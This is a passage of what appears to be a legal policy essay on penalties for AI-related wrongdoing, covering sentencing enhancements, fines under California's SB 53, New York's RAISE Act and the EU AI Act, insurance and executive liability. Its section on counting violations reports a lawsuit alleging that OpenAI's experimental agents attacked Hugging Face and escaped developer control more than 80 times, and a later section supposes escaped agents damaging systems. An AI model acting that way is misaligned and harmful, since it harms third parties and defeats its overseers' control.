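Suppose that without AI he could have imitated a grandchild well enough to cheat only six people, for $36,000. His offense level would be 11 and his sentencing range 8 to 14 months. With AI, the larger loss and greater number of victims alone raise the bottom of the range from 8 months to 37. The guidelines therefore greatly increase the sentence for the added harm AI made possible, even though neither increase refers to AI.

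Adding both of those increases is defensible because they measure different things, financial damage and the number of people wronged, even though they rise together here. Taking $360,000 from one rich man would do the same financial damage but wrong only one person. The sophistication increase is defensible if the cloning helped the scammer hide. If the judge applies it because cloning let the scammer reach more people, the judge is counting the scale of the fraud again.

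Other sentencing increases can already account for two of the Department's three reasons for the AI enhancement. The increases for loss and victims reflect the greater harm, and the increase for sophistication can reflect the difficulty of detection. The remaining reason is that AI makes the crime easier. That doesn't make an offender more blameworthy. It does matter to deterrence, because a scam that takes less effort is more profitable, but this is a weak reason to raise the bottom of the range by 11 months. Prosecutors could also charge aggravated identity theft for using a grandchild's identity, as Eichner recommends for deepfake frauds. The fixed two-year sentence for that charge would bring the range to 81 to 95 months.

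The guidelines already have a model for preventing this. If someone is convicted of a bank robbery and of a separate offence of using a gun in it, the gun offence adds at least five years. The judge then leaves the usual weapon increase out of the robbery calculation to avoid counting the gun twice. The Commission's 2025 proposal on sophisticated means had a narrower safeguard, which prevented overlap with the increases for special skills and for obstructing justice, but not with those for loss or victims. Any AI enhancement should apply only to an effect not already counted elsewhere in the sentence, so it would add nothing in this example.

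### When most offenders use AI

An enhancement is supposed to separate worse versions of an offence from ordinary ones. A two-level enhancement adds roughly 25 percent to a sentence. If 5 percent of fraudsters use AI, the enhancement raises the average fraud sentence by a little over 1 percent and singles out a small group. If 95 percent use AI, the average rises by almost 24 percent, and the enhancement works as a general increase in fraud sentences that spares only the few who don't use AI. Federal judges have seen a similar effect from the increase for using a computer in child abuse image cases.

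The Commission's rejected definition would have avoided part of this problem because it compared the offender with everyday users. Voice cloning might have qualified in 2026 and stopped qualifying once many people used it. Two scammers who did identical damage a few years apart could then have received different sentences because the public's habits had changed. The Washington Legal Foundation disliked this kind of definition that changes over time and preferred an explicit reference to AI, even if that eventually became obsolete.

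Supporters of an enhancement can reply that it was never meant to depend on the use of AI being rare. If every robber carried a gun, armed robbery would be just as dangerous, and a legislature would be foolish to drop the added penalty because guns had become normal. Keeping it would also give robbers a reason to leave their guns at home. Similarly, penalties set before voice cloning may be too low for today's typical scam, and the problem is worse because most scammers now clone voices.

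This reply works for particular uses of AI. Cloning a real person's voice exploits someone's trust in a relative, and it remains wrong however many scammers do it. A scammer who gave it up would also have to use a less effective method, like a robber who leaves his gun at home. But the reply doesn't work for AI use in general, because email programs, search engines and phones increasingly have AI built in, and fraudsters are unlikely to turn those features off to avoid 11 more months in prison. If the typical fraud has become more harmful in ways the guideline doesn't cover, the Commission can review the evidence and openly raise the starting level for fraud.

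A legislature that still wants an enhancement should therefore specify which use of AI triggers it, such as imitating a real person to gain a victim's trust, and state the harm that the existing penalty doesn't cover. It could also make the enhancement expire after five years unless lawmakers renew it. By then, court records should show how many offenders received it and whether their crimes were worse than those of offenders who didn't.

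## Setting fines and other sanctions for companies

A company can't serve a prison term, so the penalties for frontier developers are mostly fines, and a fine that would ruin one company may barely affect another. A developer with annual revenue of $50 billion would take about ten and a half minutes to earn $1 million in revenue, the maximum penalty under SB 53. The equivalent fine for a person earning $50,000 a year would be $1. A developer just above the law's $500 million revenue threshold would need about 17 and a half hours to earn the same amount.

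Courts in Germany, Finland and Sweden deal with this problem for individuals with day-fines. The judge chooses a number of days according to the seriousness of the offence, then multiplies it by a sum based on the offender's daily income. Measuring a company's fine in days of revenue works in much the same way and makes very different kinds of fine easier to compare.

### Ways to cap a fine

The table shows what several maximum fines would mean for the $50 billion developer. The $1 million daily rate is the minimum in the 2025 Senate bill on AI risk evaluation.

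| Fine | Amount | Time the developer takes to earn it |
|---|---|---|
| RAISE Act, ownership filing missing for a year | $365,000 | 4 minutes |
| SB 53, one violation | $1 million | 10.5 minutes |
| RAISE Act, one later violation | $3 million | 32 minutes |
| $1 million a day for 90 days | $90 million | 16 hours |
| EU AI Act, 3% of turnover | $1.5 billion | 11 days |
| EU AI Act, 7% of turnover | $3.5 billion | 26 days |

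A fixed cap on fines is easy to understand, but no single number suits companies of very different sizes. A cap high enough to matter to a large developer could bankrupt a startup. Per-violation caps have the same problem, although the total fine can grow with the number of violations.

Daily fines suit a breach that the company can end, such as a missing document, because the total grows until it does. They do little about a dangerous model that thousands of people have already downloaded. New York sensibly sets a daily fine for missing ownership filings, but the rate of $1,000 is less than the developer earns in a second.

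Legislatures can also tie the cap to what the company gained. New York's general criminal law allows fines on companies of up to $80,000 for a felony, or up to three times the gain from the offence, according to the New York State Senate's *Myrie Bill Increasing Corporate Penalties Signed Into Law*. If a developer saved $50 million by skipping safety tests, a similar rule would allow a fine of up to $150 million. Proving the gain is difficult, especially when the gain is reaching the market a few weeks before a competitor.

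Fines based on turnover rise as a company grows, so they burden it roughly as much as before. Economists reasonably object that if a fine is meant to make companies take account of the harm they risk, two developers that create the same danger should pay the same amount, whatever their revenue. But a large developer often gains more from the same breach, since a week's head start is worth more to a company with more customers. A fine that a company hardly notices also conveys little blame. Turnover is therefore a good basis for the maximum fine, while the danger and the company's culpability should determine how close to the maximum the fine comes.

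The EU ceiling depends on worldwide turnover in the preceding financial year, so it can lag far behind the current revenue of a fast-growing AI company. If the developer's revenue was $15 billion last year and is $50 billion now, the 3 percent ceiling is $450 million, or 0.9 percent of current revenue. A research company with billions in investment but nothing to sell has no turnover, so the EU's alternative ceiling of €15 million would apply, which might be less than the company spends on computing in a week.

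SB 53 has a similar gap. Its penalty clause, reproduced in Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*, applies only to large developers, and the $500 million revenue test for that status uses revenue from the previous calendar year. Smaller frontier developers must also report critical incidents and avoid false statements about catastrophic risk, but the clause sets no penalty if they don't. Business groups that opposed the bill argued that the law should apply based on a model's risk instead of its developer's size, and gave the Chinese company DeepSeek as an example of a small firm with a powerful model.

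SB 1047, the California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have avoided this problem by capping fines at 10 percent of the cost of the computing used to train the model, and 30 percent for later violations. For a $1 billion training run, the caps would be $100 million and then $300 million, even if the developer had never sold anything. But training costs can fall while the danger stays the same. A legislature could use whichever is higher, a share of recent revenue or a share of the training cost.

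### What counts as one violation

SB 53's penalty clause doesn't define what counts as one violation, so it is unclear how many violations a developer commits if it leaves 12 dangerous test results out of a safety report and corrects the report after 200 days. The table is based on the assumption that New York courts would apply the penalty for later violations to every violation after the first, even within the same case.

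| How the court counts | Violations | SB 53 maximum | RAISE Act maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| One false report | 1 | $1 million | $1 million |
| Each omitted result | 12 | $12 million | $34 million |
| Each day | 200 | $200 million | $598 million |
| Each result on each day | 2,400 | $2.4 billion | $7.2 billion |

The conduct is the same in every row. Under the last method, SB 53's seemingly small cap allows a larger fine on the $50 billion developer than the EU's 3 percent cap does.

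California's November 2026 lawsuit against OpenAI has the same uncertainty. The state sued after OpenAI's experimental agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, and alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The unfair competition law allows penalties of up to $2,500 per violation. The maximum would be $200,000 if a court counted 80 losses of control as the violations, but $2.5 billion if it counted one violation for each of a million customers who had relied on misleading assurances about safety.

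Legislatures can remove this uncertainty by defining what counts as one violation. California's law on how app stores and operating systems signal a user's age sets a penalty of up to $2,500 per affected child for a negligent violation and $7,500 for an intentional one, according to Public.Law's *Civil Code section 1798.503*. A false safety report has no obvious equivalent of the affected child, because it endangers everyone. A law could count each false report as one violation and add a daily fine from the day the developer learns of the error, which would at least give the developer a reason to correct the report quickly.

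### The order of the EU's ceilings

The EU AI Act caps fines at 7 percent of turnover for prohibited practices but only 3 percent for breaching the duties on general-purpose models with systemic risk. Prohibited practices include social scoring and, with exceptions for medical and safety reasons, using AI to infer employees' emotions at work. The systemic-risk duties include assessing and reducing dangers such as help with biological weapons. A company that used emotion-reading software on its call-centre staff could therefore be fined more than twice as large a share of its turnover as a developer that ignored evidence its model could help kill thousands of people.

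EU legislators justified the prohibitions in the recitals, the explanatory paragraphs at the start of the Act. They considered the prohibited practices especially harmful and abusive because such practices conflict with values such as human dignity, equality and democracy. In the recital on fines for general-purpose models, they called for "appropriate levels" but didn't explain why 3 percent is appropriate.

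The order in which legislators wrote the rules probably explains part of this. The European Commission's 2021 proposal set its highest fines, 6 percent of turnover, for prohibited practices and breaches of the rules on training data. It had no separate rules for general-purpose models. Legislators added those during negotiations and gave them the same maximum fine as most other duties.

A better argument for giving prohibited practices the higher ceiling is that nobody may use them at all, so every violation is fairly serious. Breaches of the duties on general-purpose models range from leaving a document incomplete to concealing a danger, and most will be closer to the incomplete document. This argument would justify the order of the two ceilings if they were meant for typical violations.

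But a ceiling has to fit the worst violation in its category, as the wire fraud maximum does. The EU's ceilings fail the rank test for the worst violations, because knowingly disregarding a catastrophic risk is worse than most prohibited practices, yet its ceiling is lower. The Commission's power to restrict or withdraw a dangerous model partly makes up for this, but the Commission could also use that power against a blameless company. A separate ceiling of at least 7 percent for knowingly hiding or ignoring a catastrophic risk would correct the ranking, and the 3 percent ceiling could stay for everything else.

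### How $10 million became $1 million

SB 53 once had graded penalties. In July 2025, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) published amendments that based the maximum penalty on whether the developer knew of the violation and whether the violation created a material risk of death, serious injury or catastrophe.

| Violation | July 2025 version | Law as signed |
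|---|---|---|
| Unknowing, no material risk | $10,000, with 30 days to fix a first violation | $1 million |
| Knowing without material risk, or unknowing with it | $100,000 | $1 million |
| Knowing, with material risk, first time | $1 million | $1 million |
| Knowing, with material risk, repeated | $10 million | $1 million |

The reduction from $10 million to $1 million therefore affected only the last row. For lesser violations, the maximum rose tenfold or a hundredfold. The July version did much better on the rank test because it graded penalties by culpability and danger, roughly as the British health and safety guideline does. The final law leaves that grading to the court.

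Legislators made the change to satisfy opponents. The committee's September analysis lists the lower maximum as a concession, along with a higher revenue threshold and the loss of independent audits. The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups still objected, calling $1 million excessive for what might be a paperwork error and asking for at least 60 days to fix violations. The July version had already addressed their reasonable concern about paperwork errors. It capped the penalty for an innocent one at $10,000 and waived it if the developer corrected a first error within 30 days.

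According to a floor analysis for the California Legislature (2025), Chamber of Progress, another industry group, argued more broadly that the definition of catastrophic risk was so vague that the state might penalise developers who were acting responsibly. It also warned that the bill could push AI work out of California. Vagueness is a good reason to keep penalties low for honest mistakes, but not for developers that knowingly and repeatedly create danger.

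In June 2025, New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act with maximum penalties of $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. The bill also prohibited releasing any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul proposed a rewrite that closely followed California's SB 53, dropped this prohibition and cut the maximum to $1 million for every violation, according to The American Prospect. In negotiations, legislators raised the maximum for later violations to $3 million and kept their 72-hour deadline for reporting safety incidents, according to the New York Law Journal. Hochul signed the Act a week after President Trump issued an executive order against state AI laws, as Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* (2025) notes. Matching California's law makes compliance simpler for companies that operate in both states,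 but it doesn't ensure that the penalties are high enough.

One argument for higher maximum fines is that these laws apply to very few companies. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* estimates that SB 53 covers five to eight companies, all of them large, so the state had little need to protect startups from ruinous fines. When Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he also wrote that "severe consequences for bad actors must be clear and enforceable".

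A week after signing SB 53, Newsom approved an increase in California's maximum criminal fine on companies for antitrust violations from $1 million to $6 million, according to Bloomberg Law's *Newsom Approves Higher Penalties Under California Antitrust Law* (2025). The state's attorney general had argued that the old penalties were too low to deter violations, and an earlier version of the bill would have raised the maximum to $100 million. It is hard to see why a $1 million maximum is enough for a company that conceals a risk of mass death if it is too little for one that fixes prices.

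Some of the industry's resistance has since weakened. OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53 after the Hugging Face attack (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). The following month, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused the company of breaking the law by releasing new models without risk assessments it had committed to publish (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*). Even if the accusation is correct, it doesn't prove that a higher fine would have changed OpenAI's behaviour, though a fine of $1 million per violation probably had little influence on the decision to release the models.

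### When the damage exceeds the company's assets

No fine after a catastrophe can take more than the company has. Let A be the company's assets, H the damage a disaster would do, c the cost of a precaution and d the amount by which the precaution lowers the chance of disaster. A company that cares only about money will pay for the precaution if

c < d × min(A, H)

where min(A, H) is the smaller of the two amounts. Suppose the developer has $200 billion in assets, the disaster would do $1 trillion in damage, and an extra round of testing costs $500 million and lowers the chance of disaster by 1 in 1,000. The testing prevents $1 billion of damage on average, so it is worth doing. But the company can lose at most $200 billion, so the testing saves it only $200 million on average, and it skips the testing.

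Raising the fine for the disaster to $10 trillion does not change this calculation. Dividing the harm by the chance of detection does not help either, since it only increases a sum the company already cannot pay. Shareholders are even better protected, because they can normally lose only what they invested.

The company could pay a fine for skipping the tests. In this example, the right amount would be about $1 billion, or 2 percent of its revenue, which is within the EU's ceiling but a thousand times SB 53's. Nobody can measure d well enough to calculate an actual fine this way, but the example shows how high a ceiling may need to be.

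### Punitive damages for near misses

The legal scholar Gabriel Weil has proposed using private lawsuits for the same purpose. When an AI system causes a modest harm that could easily have been a catastrophe, the court would add punitive damages for the larger risk. *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024) describes the proposal as punitive damages for harms correlated with uninsurable ones.

Suppose the developer's agents escape and do $2 million of damage to another company's systems, and a court finds that the same carelessness carried a 1 in 10,000 chance of the $1 trillion disaster. The developer could pay for $200 billion of that disaster, so no lawsuit would recover the other $800 billion. At a 1 in 10,000 chance, that is an expected loss of $80 million. If such carelessness usually leads to four smaller incidents whose victims sue, each award should include punitive damages of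 $20 million, a quarter of that loss.

This would make developers care about near misses without requiring a new regulator. But $20 million is ten times the compensation, and the US Supreme Court has said that punitive awards of more than nine times compensation will rarely be constitutional. *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* raises the same constitutional doubt. It also argues that small harms that reliably indicate a catastrophic risk may be hard to find, and that such awards would give companies a noisy signal about what to change. Juries would have to estimate probabilities on which experts disagree by a factor of thousands, and Sunstein and colleagues found that juries struggle to turn even shared outrage into consistent sums.

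The proposal also works only if someone has suffered enough harm to sue. Hugging Face might have a claim, but nobody has one against a developer that hides a test result if no harm follows. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out that tort law, the law of compensation for wrongs, also differs from state to state. The same near miss could therefore cost a company far more in one state than in another. On a penalty scale, these awards belong with fines and should be measured in the same unit, days of revenue. A court that makes such an award should subtract any fine the company has already paid for the same risk.

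### Compulsory insurance

A legislature could instead require developers to insure against the harm they might do. The insurer would charge more for dangerous practices and could inspect the company before anything went wrong. If a $10 billion policy has a 1 in 1,000 chance of paying out in full each year, the annual premium has to be at least $10 million. If the developer abandons a safeguard and the chance rises to 1 in 200, the minimum premium rises to $50 million.

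Private insurers can't cover a trillion-dollar disaster, however. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024) uses nuclear power as a precedent. American reactor operators must buy private insurance, and after a serious accident they all contribute to a shared fund for claims that exceed that coverage. The law limits their liability beyond the fund. *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* proposes that the government act as the insurer of last resort for AI and charge each developer a fee based on its risk. Those fees would affect a developer's decisions every year, whereas a fine after a disaster comes too late to prevent it. But the government would have to price risks it can't measure well, and a fee set too low would subsidize dangerous development.

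An insurance premium is a cost of doing business and conveys no blame, so it doesn't belong on a scale of punishments. The scale should include a penalty for operating without insurance, as a separate offence. The law should also bar companies from insuring against fines, because otherwise a careless developer could pass its punishment on to its insurer.

### Suspending training or deployment

An order to stop addresses the danger directly and works even if the company has no money. Gluck notes that under the RAISE Act, the attorney general can ask a court for an injunction. SB 53's penalty clause mentions only monetary penalties.

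A suspension can be compared with a fine by how much money the developer loses. The developer with $50 billion in annual revenue loses about $137 million in revenue for each day it can't sell anything, so an 11-day suspension loses it about $1.5 billion, roughly the amount of the EU's 3 percent fine. If the order covers only one model that brings in a fifth of its revenue, it takes 55 days to lose the same amount. A pause in training doesn't reduce sales at first, but if the developer spends $20 billion a year on computers it can't use for anything else, a 27-day pause wastes about $1.5 billion.

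Suspending an AI model also hurts customers who did nothing wrong, such as a hospital that relies on it. A suspension should therefore normally last only until the company has fixed the problem. A court that wants to punish the company further can fine it, which does less damage to bystanders. When a regulator stops a release as a precaution, before anyone has shown that the company broke a rule, the order shouldn't count as punishment, however much it costs the company.

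### Executives

Fines on a company fall mainly on its shareholders, most of whom never saw a safety report. An executive who approved a false report may have collected a bonus and left. Companies can often reimburse fines imposed on executives, but executives must serve prison sentences themselves.

American law already requires chief executives to certify their companies' financial statements. One who wilfully certifies a false statement can get up to 20 years in prison under a 2002 law that followed the Enron scandal. A similar signature on each safety report would establish who was responsible. Gluck notes that the version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 included a weaker measure, requiring developers to name senior staff responsible for compliance. California's law has no such requirement.

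Personal liability might drive careful people out of safety jobs, and companies might appoint someone expendable to sign. Both risks are smaller if prosecutors have to prove that the person knew the statement was false, and if the chief executive has to sign too. Penalties for individuals can go on the same scale as other prison terms. The Clean Water Act's two years for a false statement and 15 for knowing endangerment are closer comparisons than the 20 years for financial fraud, because they concern physical danger. In less serious cases, a court could temporarily ban the executive from running an AI company. British courts can disqualify company directors for up to 15 years.

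A legislature can grade the seriousness of a breach once, then set one penalty for the company and another for each person who knew about it. There is no fixed rate for converting a fine measured in days of revenue into months in prison, and the legislature doesn't need one. A large fine for the company should not reduce an executive's prison sentence.

### Dissolution

Dissolving a company is the heaviest sanction a court can impose on it, and the sponsors of the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act want to use it. Dissolution stops the company from offending again, at least under that name. But it also punishes employees, customers and small investors, and a court can't reverse it. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen collapsed after a criminal conviction in 2002. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction three years later, when almost nothing was left of the firm.

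Dissolving an AI developer might not remove the danger. The trained model is a file that a competitor could buy from the liquidator, and the engineers could start another company within weeks. A court would also have to order the model destroyed or stored securely. It could usually do that without dissolving the company, so courts should reserve dissolution for a developer that knowingly creates a catastrophic risk and has already defied a suspension.

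## Checking for expressive overreaction

Expressive overreaction occurs when lawmakers raise a penalty to signal condemnation beyond what harm, culpability or deterrence supports. Even a legislature that grades every AI offence carefully could double one penalty a year later because of a single shocking case. Critics of new technology laws often allege overreaction, and sometimes they mean little more than that they dislike the law. A useful test must therefore be able to show that a penalty is justified as well as that it is excessive.

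### Signs of an overreaction

On von Hirsch's account, every punishment conveys blame and a heavier one conveys more, so signalling condemnation is a problem only when it is excessive. If harm, culpability and deterrence together could justify at most three years for an offence and the maximum is ten, the other seven years are overreaction. In practice nobody can calculate the justified maximum, because the overall severity of a penalty scale is partly a convention. But overreaction tends to leave signs that people can look for.

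| Sign | How to check it | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| The maximum is higher than for the same harm by older means | Compare offences with equal harm and culpability in the same legal system | The new means does extra harm, or the old penalty was too low |
| Lawmakers acted after one vivid event | Ask whether they had figures on how common the harm was | The event revealed a real gap in the law |
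| Courts impose sentences far below the maximum | Make the same comparison for other offences | The maximum has to cover rare, much worse cases |
| The public thinks the offence less serious than its penalty implies | Have people rate it beside offences with similar penalties | People don't understand the harm |

The fact that a law followed a vivid event is weak evidence that the law is an overreaction. In 1937 a medicine made with a poisonous solvent killed more than 100 Americans. The next year Congress required companies to show that new drugs were safe, and few people now think that was an overreaction.

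Low sentences are also weak evidence that the maximum is too high, because they may reflect the facts of individual cases. For example, a federal judge in Manhattan decided that a year already spent in jail was enough for the creator of OnlyFake, a website that used AI to fake identity documents, according to Law360's *'OnlyFake' Website Creator Headed Home After Year In Jail*.

A gap between the penalties for the new offence and its older equivalent is better evidence, because it concerns the penalty itself. It seems reasonable to call a penalty an overreaction only if three conditions hold: there is such a gap or public ratings are clearly lower than the penalty implies, at least one other sign is present, and no innocent explanation fits.

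### How one case can raise a penalty

Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein described the likely mechanism in *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation* (1999). People judge how common a danger is partly by how easily they can think of an example. After a widely reported case, more people express concern, and others who know little about the subject take that concern as evidence. People with doubts keep quiet to avoid seeming callous. The danger then seems more plausible, which leads to more coverage. Kuran and Sunstein called this an availability cascade and thought activists and politicians sometimes start one on purpose.

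The pressure to keep quiet is probably even stronger for criminal penalties than for their main subjects, pollution and food safety. A legislator who asks whether ten years is too long for forging nude images of children will seem to be defending the forger. But a cascade can also draw attention to a harm that lawmakers have neglected for years, so it doesn't show that the concern is mistaken.

William Stuntz, a law professor at Harvard, explained in *The Pathological Politics of Criminal Law* (2001) why American penalties rise more easily than they fall. Legislators win votes by creating offences and lengthening sentences, and prosecutors gain bargaining power from both. Legislators needn't worry much about harsh results, since prosecutors decide whom to charge. Future defendants lose, but they have almost no political influence.

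An inflated maximum sentence can do harm even if nobody ever serves it. Suppose a defendant thinks he has a 40 percent chance of conviction at trial, and prosecutors offer him six months if he pleads guilty. If a conviction would bring one year, his expected sentence at trial is 4.8 months, and he should refuse the offer. If the legislature raises the maximum so that a conviction would bring seven years, his expected sentence rises to nearly 34 months, and he will probably accept. The evidence against him is the same, and only the six-month sentence appears in the court records.

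Stuntz described incentives but didn't measure their effect. Taken alone, his argument also doesn't explain why legislatures sometimes lower penalties, as Congress did in 2018 when it shortened several mandatory drug sentences.

### The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act

Computer crime gives the longest record of how American law has treated a new technology. Congress passed the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act in 1986, and critics have called it vague and draconian for much of the time since.

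The maximum sentences under the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act are lower than its reputation suggests. *Perception Versus Punishment in Cybercrime* (Graves, Acquisti and Anderson, 2019) lists a maximum of one year for a first offence of obtaining information from a computer without permission. The maximum rises to five years if the offender acted for profit or to further another crime or civil wrong, or if the information was worth more than $5,000. Computer fraud also has a five-year maximum, a quarter of the maximum for wire fraud, so the newer offence often carries a lighter maximum sentence.

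The best-known prosecution, that of Aaron Swartz, looks very different. Swartz, a programmer and activist, used the Massachusetts Institute of Technology's network to download millions of academic articles from JSTOR, a subscription database. Prosecutors charged him in 2011 with four crimes that together carried up to 35 years in prison. He died by suicide in January 2013, before his trial.

A wire fraud charge accounted for 20 of the 35 years, and the three charges under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act for only 15. After his death, the federal prosecutor in charge said her office would have recommended six months under a plea agreement, which is one-seventieth of the maximum that newspapers reported.

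A judge would have started from the federal sentencing guidelines rather than either figure. Most offences under the Act start at level 6. Graves and colleagues point out that Swartz allegedly took 4.8 million articles that cost $19 each to download, so prosecutors might have claimed a loss of about $90 million. That loss would have added 24 levels, and the range for a first offender at level 30 is 97 to 121 months, before other adjustments. Yet JSTOR still had every article, and it is hard to imagine anyone paying $90 million for them.

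The case of Andrew Auernheimer shows the same problem with a real loss. He found a flaw in an AT&T website and downloaded more than 100,000 records of iPad customers. In 2013 a court sentenced him to 41 months in prison, though an appeals court later overturned the result on jurisdictional grounds. The government calculated his offense level as 20, which carried a range of 33 to 41 months. Eight of those levels came from the $73,000 AT&T spent mailing notices to customers. Without them, his range would have been 10 to 16 months.

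Orin Kerr, a scholar of computer crime law, remarked that the guidelines effectively recommended two extra years because AT&T chose to send letters. The Commission raised the loss thresholds in 2015, so a $73,000 loss now adds six levels instead of eight. The letters would still raise the range to 27–33 months.

Kerr argues that most hacking is closer to trespass than to fraud, and that the Sentencing Commission made a mistake by grading it with the fraud guideline. That mistake seems the better explanation for these sentences, which makes the Act a doubtful example of expressive overreaction. A poorly chosen guideline can make penalties harsh even if no one meant to send a message. Kerr also thinks press reports of statutory maximums have led people to expect far longer sentences than defendants are likely to get.

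Matthew Keys, a journalist, gave a member of the hacking group Anonymous a password that let the group alter a newspaper story for about half an hour. The Department of Justice announced that he could face up to 25 years in prison. Graves, Acquisti and Anderson (2014), in *Experimental Measurement of Attitudes Regarding Cybercrime*, contrast this with California's three-year maximum for vandalism. The comparison is unfair because it sets three charges under federal law against one under state law. Keys eventually got two years, less than the three-year maximum for vandalism.

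### What makes a hack serious

Graves and his co-authors then surveyed the public in two online studies, reported in the 2019 paper, with more than 2,600 usable responses in total. The studies described a man called Tom Smith who exploits a security flaw and downloads customer records.

In one study, 223 people each judged 25 versions of the hack. Software randomly varied Tom's motive, the type and number of records, the organisation he hacked, its losses and its customers' losses. In each version, Tom received a sentence of between three months and five years, in custody or on probation, and participants moved a slider to say whether it was too low or too high. The researchers could estimate how much each fact changed the rating on a 100-point scale, and how much a longer sentence offset that effect.

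Tom's rating rose by about 10.5 points when he acted for profit instead of activism or curiosity. The estimated effect of sentence length was 8.73 points for each unit of its natural logarithm, so the increase in prison time that people would accept for a change in the facts is

multiplier = exp(effect of the change / 8.73)

For the profit motive, this gives exp(10.5 / 8.73), or about 3.3. The researchers calculated that figure, and the others in the table come from applying the same method to their estimates. The last column uses the guidelines in force when they wrote.

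| Change in the facts | Sentence increase people would accept | Effect under the guidelines |
|---|---|---|
| Tom wants money instead of evidence of corruption | 3.3 times | None directly, though the maximum can rise from one year to five |
| He takes full identity details instead of e-mail addresses | 3.8 times | About 1.25 times |
| The organisation loses $10 million instead of $1,000 | 2 times | From 0–6 months to 63–78 months |
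| He takes 100,000 records instead of 10 | 1.9 times | None directly |

Graves and colleagues call motive the most important factor, although the most sensitive data had a slightly larger effect. They suspect that participants reacted partly to the length of the data description, which makes the result for motive more reliable.

The guidelines and the public differ most on loss. In the formula used earlier for spacing, sentence = k × harm^b, these participants' judgements imply an exponent of only 0.07, compared with 0.28 for the fraud guideline. They would double the sentence only if the loss grew about 13,000-fold, whereas the guideline doubles it when the loss grows about 12-fold. The higher thresholds in force since November 2026 narrow the difference only a little, since a $10 million loss still leads to a range of 51 to 63 months.

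The other study, with 2,440 responses, consisted of six experiments in which each person read a single version of the hack. People saw the crime as more harmful and wanted harsher punishment when the loss was $5 million rather than $1,000, but they did not rate it as significantly more serious or wrongful. Whether the company or its customers lost the $5 million made no clear difference. The profit motive raised ratings of wrongfulness and seriousness.

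The participants were online workers who don't represent the American public. Tom never used the data, so the results may not apply to thieves who empty bank accounts. The researchers also don't think public opinion should decide sentences. A more important limit for spotting overreaction is that participants compared one hack with another, and people tend to judge a case against others of its own kind. So although the studies show that the guideline weighs the wrong facts in hacking cases, they don't establish whether hackers as a group get too much prison time compared with burglars.

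A legislature writing penalties for AI-assisted intrusions should still give less weight to the victim's loss than to the offender's purpose and the sensitivity of the data. Those two factors are better guides to how serious the offense is, because the cost of cleaning up depends heavily on how the victim responds.

### An increase that applies to nearly everyone

The closest precedent for a sentencing enhancement for AI use is the one for using a computer in child abuse image offences. In 1995 Congress told the Sentencing Commission to add at least two offence levels when an offender used a computer to send or advertise such images. The reasoning was plausible at the time because computers let offenders reach far more people than the post did and made offenders harder to catch. The following year, the Commission warned Congress that the enhancement treated someone who sent one picture to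 one person the same as someone who supplied thousands of people.

A 2021 Commission report found that by fiscal year 2019 the increase applied to more than 95 percent of people sentenced for possessing, receiving or distributing the images. Other increases in the same guideline had also become nearly universal. The guideline recommended an average minimum of 136 months, but the average sentence was 103 months, and fewer than a third of offenders received a sentence within the recommended range.

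The sentencing increase for using a computer meets the test for expressive overreaction better than the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act does. An offender who used a computer faces a sentence about 25 percent longer than one who sent the same images by post, and judges mostly sentence below the guideline range. The innocent explanation for the increase held in 1995 but no longer does. This doesn't mean the offences are less grave than Congress thought. The Commission wanted the guideline to be based instead on the images themselves, whether the offender took part in an online community that encourages abuse, and any other sexual offending.

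Congress may yet allow that. According to Congress.wiki, a Senate bill that Charles Grassley introduced in December 2025 would direct the Commission to revise the guideline for modern technology and different levels of culpability, and would repeal several earlier instructions. The bill would also forbid the Commission from lowering the current starting level, so Grassley evidently doesn't see it as a concession to offenders.

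Odd gradings also arise without any new technology. In *The Modern Irrationalities of American Criminal Codes*, Paul Robinson and colleagues (2010) compared Pennsylvania's legal grades for offences with residents' judgements of their seriousness. They found many conflicts and blamed decades of amendments that lawmakers had made without regard to the rest of the code. Some of those mismatches must come from haste or carelessness. A low public rating alone can't distinguish a panic from bad drafting, so the test requires a further sign.

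### When the law does too little

People who look only for overreaction will find it and miss the cases where the law has been slow or lenient about a wrong because it happened online. Graves and colleagues began their research after a student at Greenwich University received 120 hours of community service for helping to defraud an Oxford professor of £18,000 in a phishing scam. The sentencing guidelines would have started at three years for the same fraud committed face to face. The student's role as a "mule" in someone else's scheme may explain part of this large difference.

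Sexual deepfakes are the more important example. They became widely known in 2017, when a Reddit user posted videos with celebrities' faces on the bodies of pornographic performers. A few American states passed laws against them starting in 2019, but Congress didn't pass one until 2025. The EU first required its members to criminalize sharing them in 2024, through a directive. Fedorczyk finds in *The EU approach to non-consensual sexual deepfakes* that many national codes still don't criminalize it.

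Fedorczyk rejects the idea that the harm is slight because the images are fake, and argues that even the directive is too weak because it adds conditions that prosecutors must meet. Fedorczyk's strongest figures come from a survey of people whose real images were shared, 51 percent of whom had considered suicide. Fedorczyk acknowledges that such studies don't focus on deepfakes, but deepfake victims describe similar devastation.

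The public seems to agree that the wrong is serious. In *Deepfake Privacy*, Matthew Kugler and Carly Pace (2021) surveyed a representative sample of American adults. Participants saw nonconsensual sexual deepfakes as extremely harmful and overwhelmingly wanted criminal penalties for the people who made them. Labelling a video as fake made non-sexual deepfakes seem less wrong but not sexual ones, so participants weren't simply condemning anything made with the technology. But people who want a criminal penalty may not want a long one, and the survey can't settle how a deepfake compares with a fraud.

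Fedorczyk also argues for expressive law, because criminal law can change what people regard as acceptable. In a society that treats these images as a joke, people need to be told that they are abuse. Women who fear that anyone could forge an image of them may also withdraw from public life online, which is a reason to use the law to reassure people who never become victims.

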